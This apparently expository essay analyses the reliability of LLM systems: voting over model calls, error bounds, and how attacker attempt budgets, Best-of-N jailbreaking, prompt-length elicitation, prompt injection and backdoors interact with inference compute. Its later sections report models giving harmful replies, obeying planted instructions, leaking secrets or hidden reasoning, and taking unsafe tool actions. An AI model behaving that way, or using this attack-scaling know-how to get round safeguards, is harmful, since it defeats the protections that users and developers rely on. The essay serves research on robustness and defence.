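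Their test before the run was too small to reliably reveal the problem. They collected two replies for each of 10,000 steps, found no step on which both were wrong, and took this as a sign that errors were unrelated. But at one error in 1,000 replies, the expected number of such steps is 0.01 if errors are unrelated. Even if the expected number were 50 times higher, the test would usually have found none.

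The number of votes each step takes is a better warning sign, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If every step had an error rate of one in 1,000, then with k = 3 about 3,100 of the steps should take five votes, nine should take seven, and practically none should take more, but in the actual run step 10,241 took 18.

On that step, the model often read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The wrong replies described the resulting position in two different ways, so the exact comparison counted them as two candidates. After 18 votes, the right answer was three votes ahead of each. If there were no other candidates, the right answer must have had 8, 9 or 10 votes, and the wrong move the remaining 8 to 10. If the system had compared only the moves, neither would yet have been three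 votes ahead.

Further samples showed the right answer gaining a lead, so the system would probably have decided this step correctly. If p is below one half, it will probably decide the step wrongly. With p = 0.4 and a single wrong answer, the system decides correctly 23% of the time at k = 3 and 1.7% of the time at k = 10. One such step among a million is enough to ruin the task. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rephrasing the prompt between samples, so that the replies do not all depend on one unlucky wording.

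### What the puzzle made easy

Meyerson and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi to test whether a system of model calls can complete a very long task. The puzzle suits this purpose because its length can grow without limit and every correct move is known. They say they were not interested in the solution itself, which a short computer program can produce perfectly. They answer the objection that real tasks tolerate some mistakes by arguing that safety-critical work sometimes tolerates none, and that allowing no errors forces researchers to find every kind of error.

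A more serious limitation is that the prompt supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues did this to isolate execution from planning. The result therefore shows that voting can make execution reliable, but leaves open whether it can do the same for planning. Voting on every step also cannot correct a bad plan, since all the replies follow it.

The puzzle was also already divided into tiny steps, each with one right answer that a program could compare character by character. The current position contained everything the model needed to choose the next move. METR gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A prompt for the next step would have to include that history, and ten good replies might propose ten different fixes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to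 judge whether two answers are equivalent, which would add that model's errors to the vote. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way.

In a smaller experiment, the system found the steps itself. One group of calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and other calls voted on the proposals. The system repeated this until the pieces were small enough to solve. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% on six-digit numbers, well above its accuracy in a single call. This is a step towards planning, but multiplication has exact answers and a well-known way to divide the work.

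### How many calls a chain needs

Could a cleverer way of combining replies avoid the logarithmic factor in s ln s? Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that it could not, if nothing tells the system whether a step was right. Let γ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one, and δ the permitted chance that the whole chain fails. If each step has at most A possible wrong answers, a plurality vote at every step needs at most on the order of

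n γ^(−2) log(An/δ)

calls for n steps. For the lower bound, they construct a branching path with two choices at each point, where the model slightly favours the right one. After a wrong turn, everything looks exactly as it would on the right path, so later replies never reveal the mistake. Any method that samples only at its current position and cannot go back then needs at least

(n / 4γ²) log(n/8δ)

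calls on average. At a 40% error rate, γ is 0.2, and a million-step chain with δ = 5% needs at least 92 calls per step. The voting rule in MAKER takes 210, so no better rule could save much more than half.

Checking each step with a verifier keeps the number of calls per step from growing with the logarithm of the chain's length. If a perfect verifier uses as much compute as one reply, retrying each step until the verifier accepts it takes an average of 2/(1 − e) calls per step, or about 2.02 at a 1% error rate. An imperfect verifier accepts some wrong steps, so the chance of an error still grows with the length of the chain. At the same 1% error rate, if the verifier accepts 5% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones, about one accepted step in 1,900 is wrong, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 59% of the time.

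When checks are expensive, it can be cheaper to check less often and go back to the last accepted point after a failure. If a perfect check costs c times as much as one step, checking every k steps gives an expected total cost of

(n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)^(−k).

Longer segments need fewer checks but waste more work when a segment fails. When the error rate e is small, the best segment length k is close to √(c/e). With c = 1 and e = 1%, the best length is about ten steps.

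Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with large numbers. The model got 4.9% of the steps wrong, so (1 − e)^n predicts that 45% of unchecked chains succeed, and 51 of 100 did. Checking every four steps cut the failures to 1 in 100 chains and took about as much computation as 25 steps, exactly as they had predicted. However, a program outside the model composed the four calculations for each check, and such help isn't available in most tasks. The error rate for repeated samples also varied sharply between positions in the chain, so votes at some positions would need a much larger lead than the average suggests.

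### Chains of mathematics problems

In the same study, Zhao and colleagues also tested a less uniform task. They linked competition mathematics problems into chains of 16, so that each problem used the answer to the one before. The problems vary in difficulty and share no procedure, but their answers are still easy to compare. GPT-6 Astra worked through 70 of these chains in several ways.

| Method | Chains with every answer right | Input tokens per chain |
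|---|---|---|
| Whole chain in one call | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One problem per call, with the full history | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One problem per call, with only the answer it needs, and a model's check | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

Giving each call the full history used the most input and helped little. The checked version with short prompts made no mistakes, but it got only six more chains right than a single call, which used less than half as much input.

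Splitting the task may not be worthwhile for a strong model and a chain this short, but the advantage should grow with the chain's length. If the single-call error rate stayed at about 0.6% per problem, one call would get a chain of 160 problems entirely right only 41% of the time.

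## How small the error must be against an attacker

An attacker looks for inputs that are likely to make a system fail, so a low error rate on a fixed set of questions gives little protection. For a chat model, the error is usually a harmful reply that its developer trained it not to give. Security researchers call an input that gets past this training a jailbreak. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output, or the share of targets for which at least one of a stated number of attempts succeeds.

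Even if a model gives harmful replies to only 0.1% of the harmful requests in a test, an attacker who finds one request that always gets a harmful reply can reuse it and share it with others.

### Attempt budgets

Attackers can also try again. By the formula for pass@k, at least one of M independent attempts, each with success probability δ, succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − δ)^M.

If the model errs with probability δ = 0.1% on each attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of causing at least one error. To keep this total risk below 1% over a million attempts, δ has to be about one in 100 million. The union bound, which limits the total risk over M attempts to at most Mδ, gives nearly the same figure. It also holds for dependent attempts, as long as the error probability is at most δ on every input the attacker might choose.

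| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if δ = 0.1% | δ needed for a total risk of 1% | Votes needed at p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 | 208 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 1 in 100 million | 332 |
| 1,000,000,000 | practically 100% | 1 in 100 billion | 456 |

A model with an error probability of one in 100,000, the "five nines" that Barak mentioned, would almost certainly fail at least once in a million attempts. Even if a company limits each account to 100 attempts, 10,000 attackers can make a million between them.

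The last column shows that a thousand times as many attempts require only 124 more votes. This figure assumes that a single run is right at least two times in three on every input the attacker tries.

### One choice of randomness for every input

A stricter requirement is that the attacker fail even with unlimited attempts and full knowledge of the system's random numbers. Leonard Adleman showed in 1978 how exponentially small error makes this possible. He considered algorithms with one-sided error, but the argument also works for BPP.

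There are 2^n inputs of n bits. Suppose the system errs with probability below 2^(−n) on each of them, and let r be the complete list of random numbers it uses in a run. For any one input, the system fails on less than a share 2^(−n) of all possible lists. Adding this up over the inputs, the share of lists that fail on at least one input is less than

2^n × 2^(−n) = 1.

At least one list therefore works on every n-bit input. With that list built in, the system becomes a deterministic program that never errs on these inputs. Reading the list doesn't help the attacker, because no n-bit input causes an error.

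Majority voting needs only about 12.5 votes per bit of input to reach this level, because the bound for p = 2/3, exp(−k/18), falls below 2^(−n) once k exceeds 18n ln 2. For n = 1,000, that takes 12,477 votes. The argument shows that a good list exists but doesn't give a way to find one. Another 249 votes solve this problem, because they lower the error by a further factor of a million, so that a list picked at random works on all inputs with a probability of at least 99.9999%.

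A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of plain text. There are 100,000^1,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and covering them all takes about 207,000 votes. That is a lot of computation, but the number of votes grows only linearly with the length of the prompt, while the number of possible prompts grows exponentially.

### Why voting does not give a model this guarantee

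Adleman's argument requires p to exceed one half by a fixed margin on every input. Suppose a model correctly refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time in nearly every wording, but only 40% of the time in one unusual wording. Voting makes the system worse on that wording, because with 12,477 votes on whether to comply, it practically always complies. Fixing the random numbers would make this failure permanent.

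Voting does help on the other wordings, where harmful replies are random errors. The attacker then gains nothing by repeating one of those wordings and has to search for an input on which the model usually complies. If a share z of the inputs the attacker tries at random are of this kind, the search takes 1/z attempts on average. Keeping the total risk to 1% over a million attempts again requires z to be about one in 100 million, and more votes do not lower z. A skilled attacker may learn from failed attempts and find such an input much sooner.

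### Errors close to a correct input

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) worked out how rare bad inputs would have to be for an attacker not to find one nearby, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They did this for image classifiers, which are networks that assign a label to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it.

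Treat a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. Suppose that the classifier is right at this point and wrong everywhere beyond a flat boundary at distance d. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every number. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is itself normally distributed with standard deviation s. The noisy picture is therefore wrong with probability

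Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t.

| Distance to the boundary | Share of noisy pictures that the classifier gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 1s | 16% |
| 2s | 2.3% |
| 3s | 0.13% |
| 4s | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5s | 3 in 10 million |
| 8s | 6 in 10^16 |

The error rate has to fall roughly as exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance to the boundary, so doubling that distance requires raising a small error rate to roughly the fourth power. Random testing is also a poor guide to an attacker's chances. At s = 0.1, a classifier with a 1% error rate in noise has an error only 0.23 away from the original picture. The small colour pictures in the CIFAR-10 data set contain 3,072 numbers each, and the noise typically moves them by 5.54. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs to move a picture less than a twentieth as far.

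Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection and found that most results lay close to the formula, even though real classifiers do not have perfectly flat boundaries. A classifier trained to resist small attacks on CIFAR-10 deviated the most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted. One trained on handwritten digits was a clear exception, because it resisted small changes well but did worse in random noise than an ordinary classifier.

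The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a share μ of noisy pictures is wrong, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −sΦ^(−1)(μ), whatever shape the set of errors has. A flat boundary achieves this maximum. The theorem is about noisy starting points, so the bound may not hold for a particular clean picture.

Both results assume that noise leaves the correct label unchanged. They also concern error on noisy inputs, which can differ greatly from error on ordinary test pictures. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) examined a visual task where the true boundary between classes was known. Ordinary test errors mostly lay near that boundary, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to realistic pictures removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training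 with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. A low test error is therefore reassuring only if the test covers the inputs an attacker can reach.

Significant protection requires error rates far below what anyone can get by training on noisy data alone. At s = 0.6, Ford and colleagues calculate that errors lie more than 5 units away only if the error rate is below 10^(−15), and a change of 5 units to an ImageNet picture is barely visible. One of their classifiers, trained on noise with s = 0.15, was right on 99.9% of noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of new ones. The formula also applies to newer classifiers, but it doesn't transfer directly to text, where inputs are discrete and changing one word can change the right answer.

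### Prompt length

For language models, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, relate the probability of a behaviour to the length of a prompt that can bring it out. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component with a small weight α, and P₊ is the well-behaved rest. After a prompt s, the weights change by Bayes' rule. The odds of the bad component are multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s), the ratio of the probabilities that the two components give to the prompt.

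Suppose that each sentence of some prompt multiplies this ratio by e^β. The odds then grow exponentially with the number of sentences, and the bad component becomes the more likely one after about ln(1/α)/β of them. The theorem states that there is a prompt of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the model behaves almost as badly as P₋ does, with ε as the permitted difference on a scale from −1 to 1.

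With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences for α = 10^(−6) and 6.3 sentences for α = 10^(−12). Making the bad component a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences. For the formula to give 100 sentences, α would have to be below 10^(−215). In this model, as with the distance to a boundary, the defender must reduce the probability exponentially to make linear progress.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an older model from Meta. They could not extract its true components, so they used a copy trained to behave badly in place of P₋. For behaviours such as expressing disagreeable attitudes, they estimate that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30, which puts α between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Their fit to one such behaviour predicted that the model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, and the observed number was roughly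 the same. If these estimates are right, a weight close to the one in 100 million from the attempt budget did not stop an attacker who could choose the prompt.

The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad after every prompt, and that further sentences keep distinguishing it from the rest at an average rate of at least β. It does not cover a model that gives the behaviour a probability of exactly zero. The prompt length it gives is sufficient for the attacker, but shorter prompts may also work, so a tiny α does not prove that the model is safe.

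Training can change β as well as α. The estimated β was about five times as high for the safety-trained Llama model as for the version before that training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with a prompt.

### Random self-reduction

For some mathematical functions, a solver with high average accuracy can be used to answer every input correctly. The method, called random self-reduction, answers a hard input by running the solver on randomly chosen inputs and computing the answer from the results.

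In arithmetic modulo 7, only remainders after division by 7 count. Suppose a program computes f(x) = 3x in this arithmetic correctly except at x = 2, where it is always wrong. Running it repeatedly at 2 and voting would never help. But f(2 + r) − f(r) = f(2) for every r, so one can pick r at random, run the program at 2 + r and at r, and subtract. The result is wrong only if one of the two calls is at 2, which happens when r = 0 or r = 2. The procedure therefore succeeds for five of the seven values of r, or with probability 5/7, and voting over enough fresh choices of r makes the error probability as small as one likes.

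The same trick works for any linear function over a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The input x can be a long list of such numbers. If the program is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, then

program(x + r) − program(r)

is wrong with probability at most 2ε, because x + r and r are each uniformly random. At ε = 1%, a majority of nine such results is wrong less than once in a million, on every x. The attacker can choose x but has no influence on which inputs the program receives. Random self-reduction has turned a systematic error into a random one, which voting alone cannot do.

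To compute a polynomial of degree d at x, one picks a random line through x, runs the program at d + 1 other points on the line, and reconstructs the value at x from the results. The chance of failure is at most (d + 1)ε, where ε is the program's average error, so polynomials of higher degree need a more accurate program. At degree 100, this bound guarantees that an attempt succeeds with probability at least two thirds only if ε is at most about 0.33%.

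*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) applies this to backdoors, which are failures that someone has planted in a model for a secret kind of input to trigger. A model whose backdoor is rarely triggered can still do very well on average. If the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, a user can query the model only at random points and compute the answer from the replies. The trigger then has almost no chance of reaching the model, though the user never learns whether there was one. The paper has a similar result for functions that consist mostly of a few large Fourier coefficients, and leaves open whether the method also works for broader families of functions common in real data.

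Nobody knows such a reduction for open-ended language. It would have to turn a request into random requests whose distribution does not depend on the original, then compute the wanted reply from the replies to them. Paraphrasing a request keeps the reply usable but also keeps the topic and intent, so a model that fails because of the request's meaning will fail on the paraphrases too. Replacing the request with an unrelated one hides it completely but leaves no operation like subtraction to recover the answer. Many requests also have more than one good answer, so there is no single function f to compute.

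Even precisely stated problems may not have a random self-reduction. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow proved in 1993 that if an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check) had a random self-reduction that fixes all its queries in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Most complexity theorists think it does not collapse.

### How attack success grows with attempts

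Without such a reduction, a defender has to rely on measured success rates. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) submitted up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests to the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply to 0.6% of the requests when each was submitted once, unaltered. At least one attempt succeeded for 41% of the requests after 100 variations and for 78% after 10,000. For GPT-4o, the figures were 50% and 89%, and the run with 100 attempts cost $9.

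With 500 attempts, attackers who varied a request succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as those who repeated it unchanged, depending on the model. Most of the attacker's gain therefore came from changing the input rather than from random sampling.

When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they produced harmful replies only about 20% of the time on average. If every prompt worked exactly 20% of the time, a majority of 103 votes on whether to comply would be wrong less than once in 100 million times, which meets the budget for a million attempts. But some of the prompts may have worked more than half the time. The experiment also stopped at the first harmful reply, whereas an attacker facing a vote would look for prompts that work reliably.

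The negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts, the same pattern as for coverage. Forecasts for the largest budgets based on the first 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and they tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to attack. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two figures above imply an exponent of about 0.28. If this trend continued, an attacker would need about a billion attempts per request to succeed on 99% of the requests.

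This slow approach to 100% is little reassurance to a defender, because the power law describes the hardest requests, after attacks on most of the others have already succeeded. When the success rate is still close to zero, as a defender wants, the average of 1 − (1 − p)^M is close to M times the average of p, where p is now the chance that one attempt succeeds. The success rate then grows in proportion to the number of attempts and depends mainly on the easiest requests.

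### From a power law to an exponential

A stronger attack can change the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain repeated sampling with sampling after optimized attack prompts, on openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the share of requests that still held after k attempts with

C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk).

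If μ is zero, this is a power law. If μ is above zero, the exponential factor eventually dominates and the number of remaining requests falls quickly.

Which of the two cases applies depends on how safe the safest requests are. Let e^(−μ) be the highest chance, over all requests, that a single reply is safe. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, then μ = 0 and there are always some requests that take very many attempts to produce a harmful reply. If even the safest request produces a harmful reply 5% of the time, the chance that 100 attempts at any given request all produce safe replies is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. To get the full formula, Halder and colleagues also assume that the share of requests whose chance of a safe reply is within a small relative distance x of the highest is proportional to x^ν.

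Without an attack prompt, the curves roughly followed a power law. With strong attack prompts, the curves for Llama-3.2-3B and several larger open models bent downwards, as the exponential factor predicts. The curve for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack. Halder and colleagues conclude that the shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. The attack prompts were not tailored to each model and the systems had no extra defences, so the results do not measure how well a determined attacker would do or how well a well-protected product would resist.

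Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both laws. Over 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. This fits a distribution in which the logarithm of the success probability is roughly normal across requests. Such a distribution has fewer very hard requests than a power law requires, so extrapolating a fixed exponent underestimates the attacker's success.

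Biroli also argues that the switch to an exponential may come from the size of the test set, since the hardest request in any finite set eventually dominates the average. Random subsets of the 400 requests behaved this way, and the switch came later in larger subsets. A strong attack raises the success probability on every request, so it would make the switch come earlier even if the underlying law stayed the same. But Biroli tested only independent random variations, on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so this explanation remains untested for optimized prompts. Whether it is right matters mainly for predicting how many requests outside the test set would resist the attack, since the attack eventually succeeds on every request in the set either way.

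Some attacks fit neither smooth distribution. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts. With such a mixture, the average success rate rises steeply over the first few attempts and then hardly moves, so a defender who fits a curve to the early part could badly misjudge the rest.

### False alarms in the count

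Automated judges, usually other language models, decide whether an attack has succeeded. If a judge wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless replies as harmful, it will count the attack as successful on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each, even if the attacked model never wrote anything harmful.

Of the same set of replies, one of Biroli's two judges labelled 4.4% as harmful and the stricter one labelled 0.3%. When people checked one model's flagged replies blind, they found that 14% of those flagged by the more lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter one. The exponent rose with both judges, so false alarms do not seem to explain the rise, but the absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge.

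*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an even larger effect from repeating the same request unchanged. The attack appeared to succeed on 100% of requests when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The success rate was 50% when a language model judged the responses and 42% in an informal manual review, which is still high for an attack that only repeats the request.

Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand, which removes false alarms but causes a smaller error in the other direction. Their program stopped trying a request once the judge flagged a reply. If a reviewer later rejected the flag, the request counted as a failed attack, even though the attacker could have kept trying. Hughes and colleagues attribute the apparent plateau for some models at large budgets to these early stops.

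### The comparison with cryptography

In cryptography, a little more work for the defender multiplies the attacker's work. AES, the standard method for encrypting data, scrambles each block in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key takes about 40% more work but multiplies the number of possible keys by 2^128. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut much faster than trying keys, but researchers have searched for decades without finding a practical one.

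Voting would give the defender a similar advantage if every input met the condition it requires. At p = 2/3, doubling the number of votes from 332 to 664 lowers the error bound from one in 100 million to one in 10^16, so an attacker would need 100 million times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

The defender does much worse in Wolf and colleagues' theory. If a system samples n replies and uses a perfect score to return the best behaved one, the prompt length that guarantees the attacker success grows by only ln(n)/β. At β = 5, a thousand times as much computation adds 1.4 sentences to that length. Fixed instructions at the start of every conversation do better in this theory, because the length the attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. But the attacker can match them with a longer prompt, using about as much computation as the defender.

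The defender can't identify attacks in advance, so it also has to protect ordinary conversations. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker and every request gets 332 votes, the defender makes 332,000 model calls for each attack attempt.

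## Using inference compute to resist attacks

Voting makes a model's usual response to a prompt more likely to be its final answer, so it cannot help with a prompt that usually gets a harmful reply. Longer reasoning might help, because it can change the usual response. Most earlier defences relied on adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs and requires the developer to know the kinds of attack in advance. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, said in 2024 that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) quotes this remark and tests whether more reasoning works better. Barak, who debated Karnofsky about the cost of reliability in 2023, was one of its three lead authors.

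In *Paradigms and Robustness*, Wei (2024) explained why reasoning should help models resist attacks. A model that answers at once has to interpret the prompt, respond to it and judge whether the response is safe, all in one pass. A reasoning model can draft a response and then consider whether to return it. Wei did not expect this to settle cases where the safety policy was ambiguous.

### Attacker effort against reasoning

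Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They varied how much the models reasoned and how much effort the attacker put in, and measured how often the attack succeeded. Depending on the attack, effort meant the length of the attacker's text, the number of attempts, the number of optimization steps or the number of instructions planted on a web page. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks and received no information about the kind of attack.

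Most of the tasks had unambiguous rules for correct behaviour. In one set, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as the right answer plus one. For attack texts of a fixed length, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned more, but longer texts succeeded more often.

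More reasoning also helped against an automated attacker that had up to 25 attempts and could learn from its failures. When the attacker planted instructions on a web page, more reasoning brought the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. The most powerful attacker could set some of the network's internal inputs directly, which ordinary users cannot do. When those inputs had no limit, this attacker soon succeeded almost every time, but more reasoning still helped the model on nearly all tasks.

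As the model reasoned more, the attack success rate sometimes rose before it fell, because with very little reasoning the model could fail to carry out what the attacker wanted. Someone who tested only two low reasoning settings could therefore wrongly conclude that more reasoning helps the attacker.

### When the rules are unclear

When the requests were for harmful information, however, an automated attacker with up to 25 attempts succeeded within a few at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between OpenAI's policies and the program that graded the replies. Many requests concerned information with both harmless and harmful uses. The model could give a general answer that the policies allowed, and the grader would still count it as a success for the attacker.

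A second test supports this explanation. When the test used a set of OpenAI's own unambiguous rules, the same kind of attacker succeeded less often as the model reasoned more. More reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unusual prompt, but it cannot settle what the rule should have been. The study compares the model to a judge, whose care in applying the law does not close loopholes in it. The information can do much the same harm whether the model broke its policy or the policy had a gap.

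More reasoning did help models resist harmful requests when the attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 requests that OpenAI's policies prohibit and averaged the scores of the worst tenth of replies to each request. This average improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

### Whether the decline is exponential

Zaremba and colleagues claim that the attack success rate tends to zero, but they don't say how fast. This is weaker than claiming exponential decay, because a power law also tends to zero. The table compares an exponential curve and a power law that both pass through 40% at one unit of compute and 10% at two.

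| Units of compute | Success rate, exponential | Success rate, power law | Chance of no success in 100 samples, exponential | Chance of no success in 100 samples, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 53% | 8% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 53% |

At eight units, the two curves' success rates differ by a factor of 256, but 100 samples would most likely contain no success under either. Rejecting the power law at that point with 95% confidence would take about 480 samples without a success. A chart on which the success rate reaches zero therefore does not show how fast the true probability falls.

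Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels, so each level received 80 prompts transferred from the others.

| Level of reasoning | Average attempts per successful attack | Chance of success per attempt | Transferred prompts that succeeded |
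|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

The third column is calculated from the second, on the assumption that all attempts at a level were equally likely to succeed. With 20 successes per level, the standard error of the average number of attempts is about 2.3 at the lowest level and 4.9 at the highest. The difference between the two averages is therefore only a little more than two standard errors.

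Exponential decay from the first level to the fifth would put the middle three averages at 13.2, 15.8 and 18.9 attempts, while a straight line between the same two points would put them at 13.9, 16.8 and 19.7. The measured values lie within about one standard error of both predictions. The levels are also only settings, so equal steps between them may not add equal amounts of computation. These data show that more reasoning makes attacks harder, but they cannot show that the decline is exponential.

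The gain is also small compared with the advantage an attacker gets from retrying. If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success.

The results for transferred prompts fit either a slow decline or a floor near 20%. Running each transferred prompt 50 times at the highest level would show whether a vote could remove the remaining successes.

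### When longer reasoning does not protect

Asking for more reasoning helped on average, but not with every reply. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of replies with the most reasoning than on replies of median length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model got stuck in unproductive loops in these cases. Stronger attacks may also have caused both the long reasoning and the failures.

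An attacker may also be able to influence how much the model reasons. The study found an attack that made the model easier to mislead by reducing how much it reasoned, and the attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Defenders can check the logs for unusually short or long reasoning, since both are warning signs.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The attacker's budget was small, since the attacks came from fixed test sets and did not adapt to the model.

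When only the final answer counted, the results resembled OpenAI's. As QwQ-32B's reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. It avoided revealing a secret in its prompt in about 80% of cases, up from 60%. Longer reasoning probably helped it follow its explicit instructions to resist such attacks. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests, where the right response is more often a matter of judgement. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

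The trend reversed when forbidden text in the reasoning also counted as a failure. R1-Qwen-14B then resisted about 90% of planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning but fewer than 20% with 16,000. If every token carried the same small risk of revealing something forbidden, the total risk would grow with the number of tokens, as an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. Resistance of 90% after 100 tokens would then fall to 0.9^160, or about one in 20 million, after 16,000. The actual decline was much slower, which suggests that the risk is concentrated in certain prompts or parts of the reasoning.

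The decline also comes partly from how it is measured, because adding text to a chain can never remove forbidden text already in it. Whether the decline matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who plants an instruction usually cares only about the model's final action, so mentioning the instruction in the reasoning does little harm. But if the attacker wants a password or dangerous information, they can take it directly from the reasoning.

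Hiding the reasoning, as several companies do, removes most, but not all, of this problem. A model may use software tools while it reasons, and an unsafe action does harm even if nobody sees the reasoning. In a simulation of such tools, Phi-4-reasoning avoided every unsafe action with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% with 8,000. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, attackers made both o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

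### Why robust models gain more

More reasoning helped much less with altered pictures. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of o1 that could process images misclassified 46% of a set of altered pictures with little reasoning and 39% at the highest level shown. The 200 pictures came from earlier attacks on other models, not from attacks on o1 itself.

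McDonald and colleagues propose that extra inference compute helps more when the model's training data resemble the parts of the attacked input. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). A model can follow an instruction to resist an attack only if it still recognises what is in the input. If an altered image misleads the part of the network that processes images, the model's reasoning starts from a false description.

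The experiment compared three versions of a small model with different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker had full access to the network, could change each colour value in the picture by up to a quarter of its range, and had up to 100 optimization steps. The prompt either contained no protective text, or gave a written description once or five times and told the model to trust it when it conflicted with the picture. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed.

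| Adversarial training | No protective text | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The protective text helped the most robust model far more than the others, in number of steps and in proportion. But this is weak evidence about the effect of compute, because the text contained the right answer and so gave the model information as well as more to process. Most of the gain also came from the first copy, and the standard errors of the last two averages in the bottom row are more than eight steps each.

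In a test closer to the hypothesis, the researchers let InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that accepts images, reason for up to thousands of tokens about each image. More reasoning made the model substantially more robust only after they had trained its image-processing part to resist altered images.

The three smaller models also classified the 200 altered pictures with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points for the model without adversarial training and by 9.5 and 11 points for the other two. Only the last two gains were statistically significant at the 1% level, but 200 pictures are too few to establish that the three gains differ.

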